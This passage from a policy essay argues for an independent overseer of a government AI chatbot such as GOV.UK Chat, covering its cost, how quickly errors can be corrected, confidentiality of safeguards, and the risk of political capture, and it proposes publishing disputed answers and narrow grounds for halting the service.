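Such a unit would cost £3 million a year if it employed 30 people at £100,000 each. That is about £27 a question at GOV.UK Chat's early rate of 300 questions a day, but less than a tenth of a penny at ten million a day. To limit the expense while the service is young, a government could start with a few auditors who also inspect other automated systems, then expand the unit as the service grows.

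Officials may also worry that oversight will cause delays, particularly when an answer needs urgent correction. The overseer shouldn't have to approve repairs. An operator could correct a medicine dose in the system's answers at once and report the change afterwards, while a planned switch to a new model could wait a few weeks for tests.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Suppliers have trade secrets, and a full list of safeguards would help attackers. Governments also like to settle such matters privately. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process between the White House and AI companies in which many details are confidential. But inspectors can read confidential material without publishing it. The EU's July amendment offers a reasonable compromise. It requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations, including the parties'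 names and the main content, while respecting confidential information. An overseer could follow the same rule and state how much it had left out.

The most serious objection is that politicians could take control of the overseer. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law required. An overseer appointed by the legislature for a long fixed term would be harder to remove, though a governing party with a large majority could still choose a loyal one or cut its budget. Universities, charities and journalists should therefore keep an independent right to test the service and publish what they find.

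A captured overseer could also misuse the power to halt the system. It might stop the chatbot from answering questions on a topic because the chatbot had contradicted the president about grocery prices, and call the answer an error. Limiting halts to mistakes about entitlements, deadlines, health and physical safety would reduce this risk, especially if the overseer had to publish the disputed answer and the evidence against it on the day of the halt.
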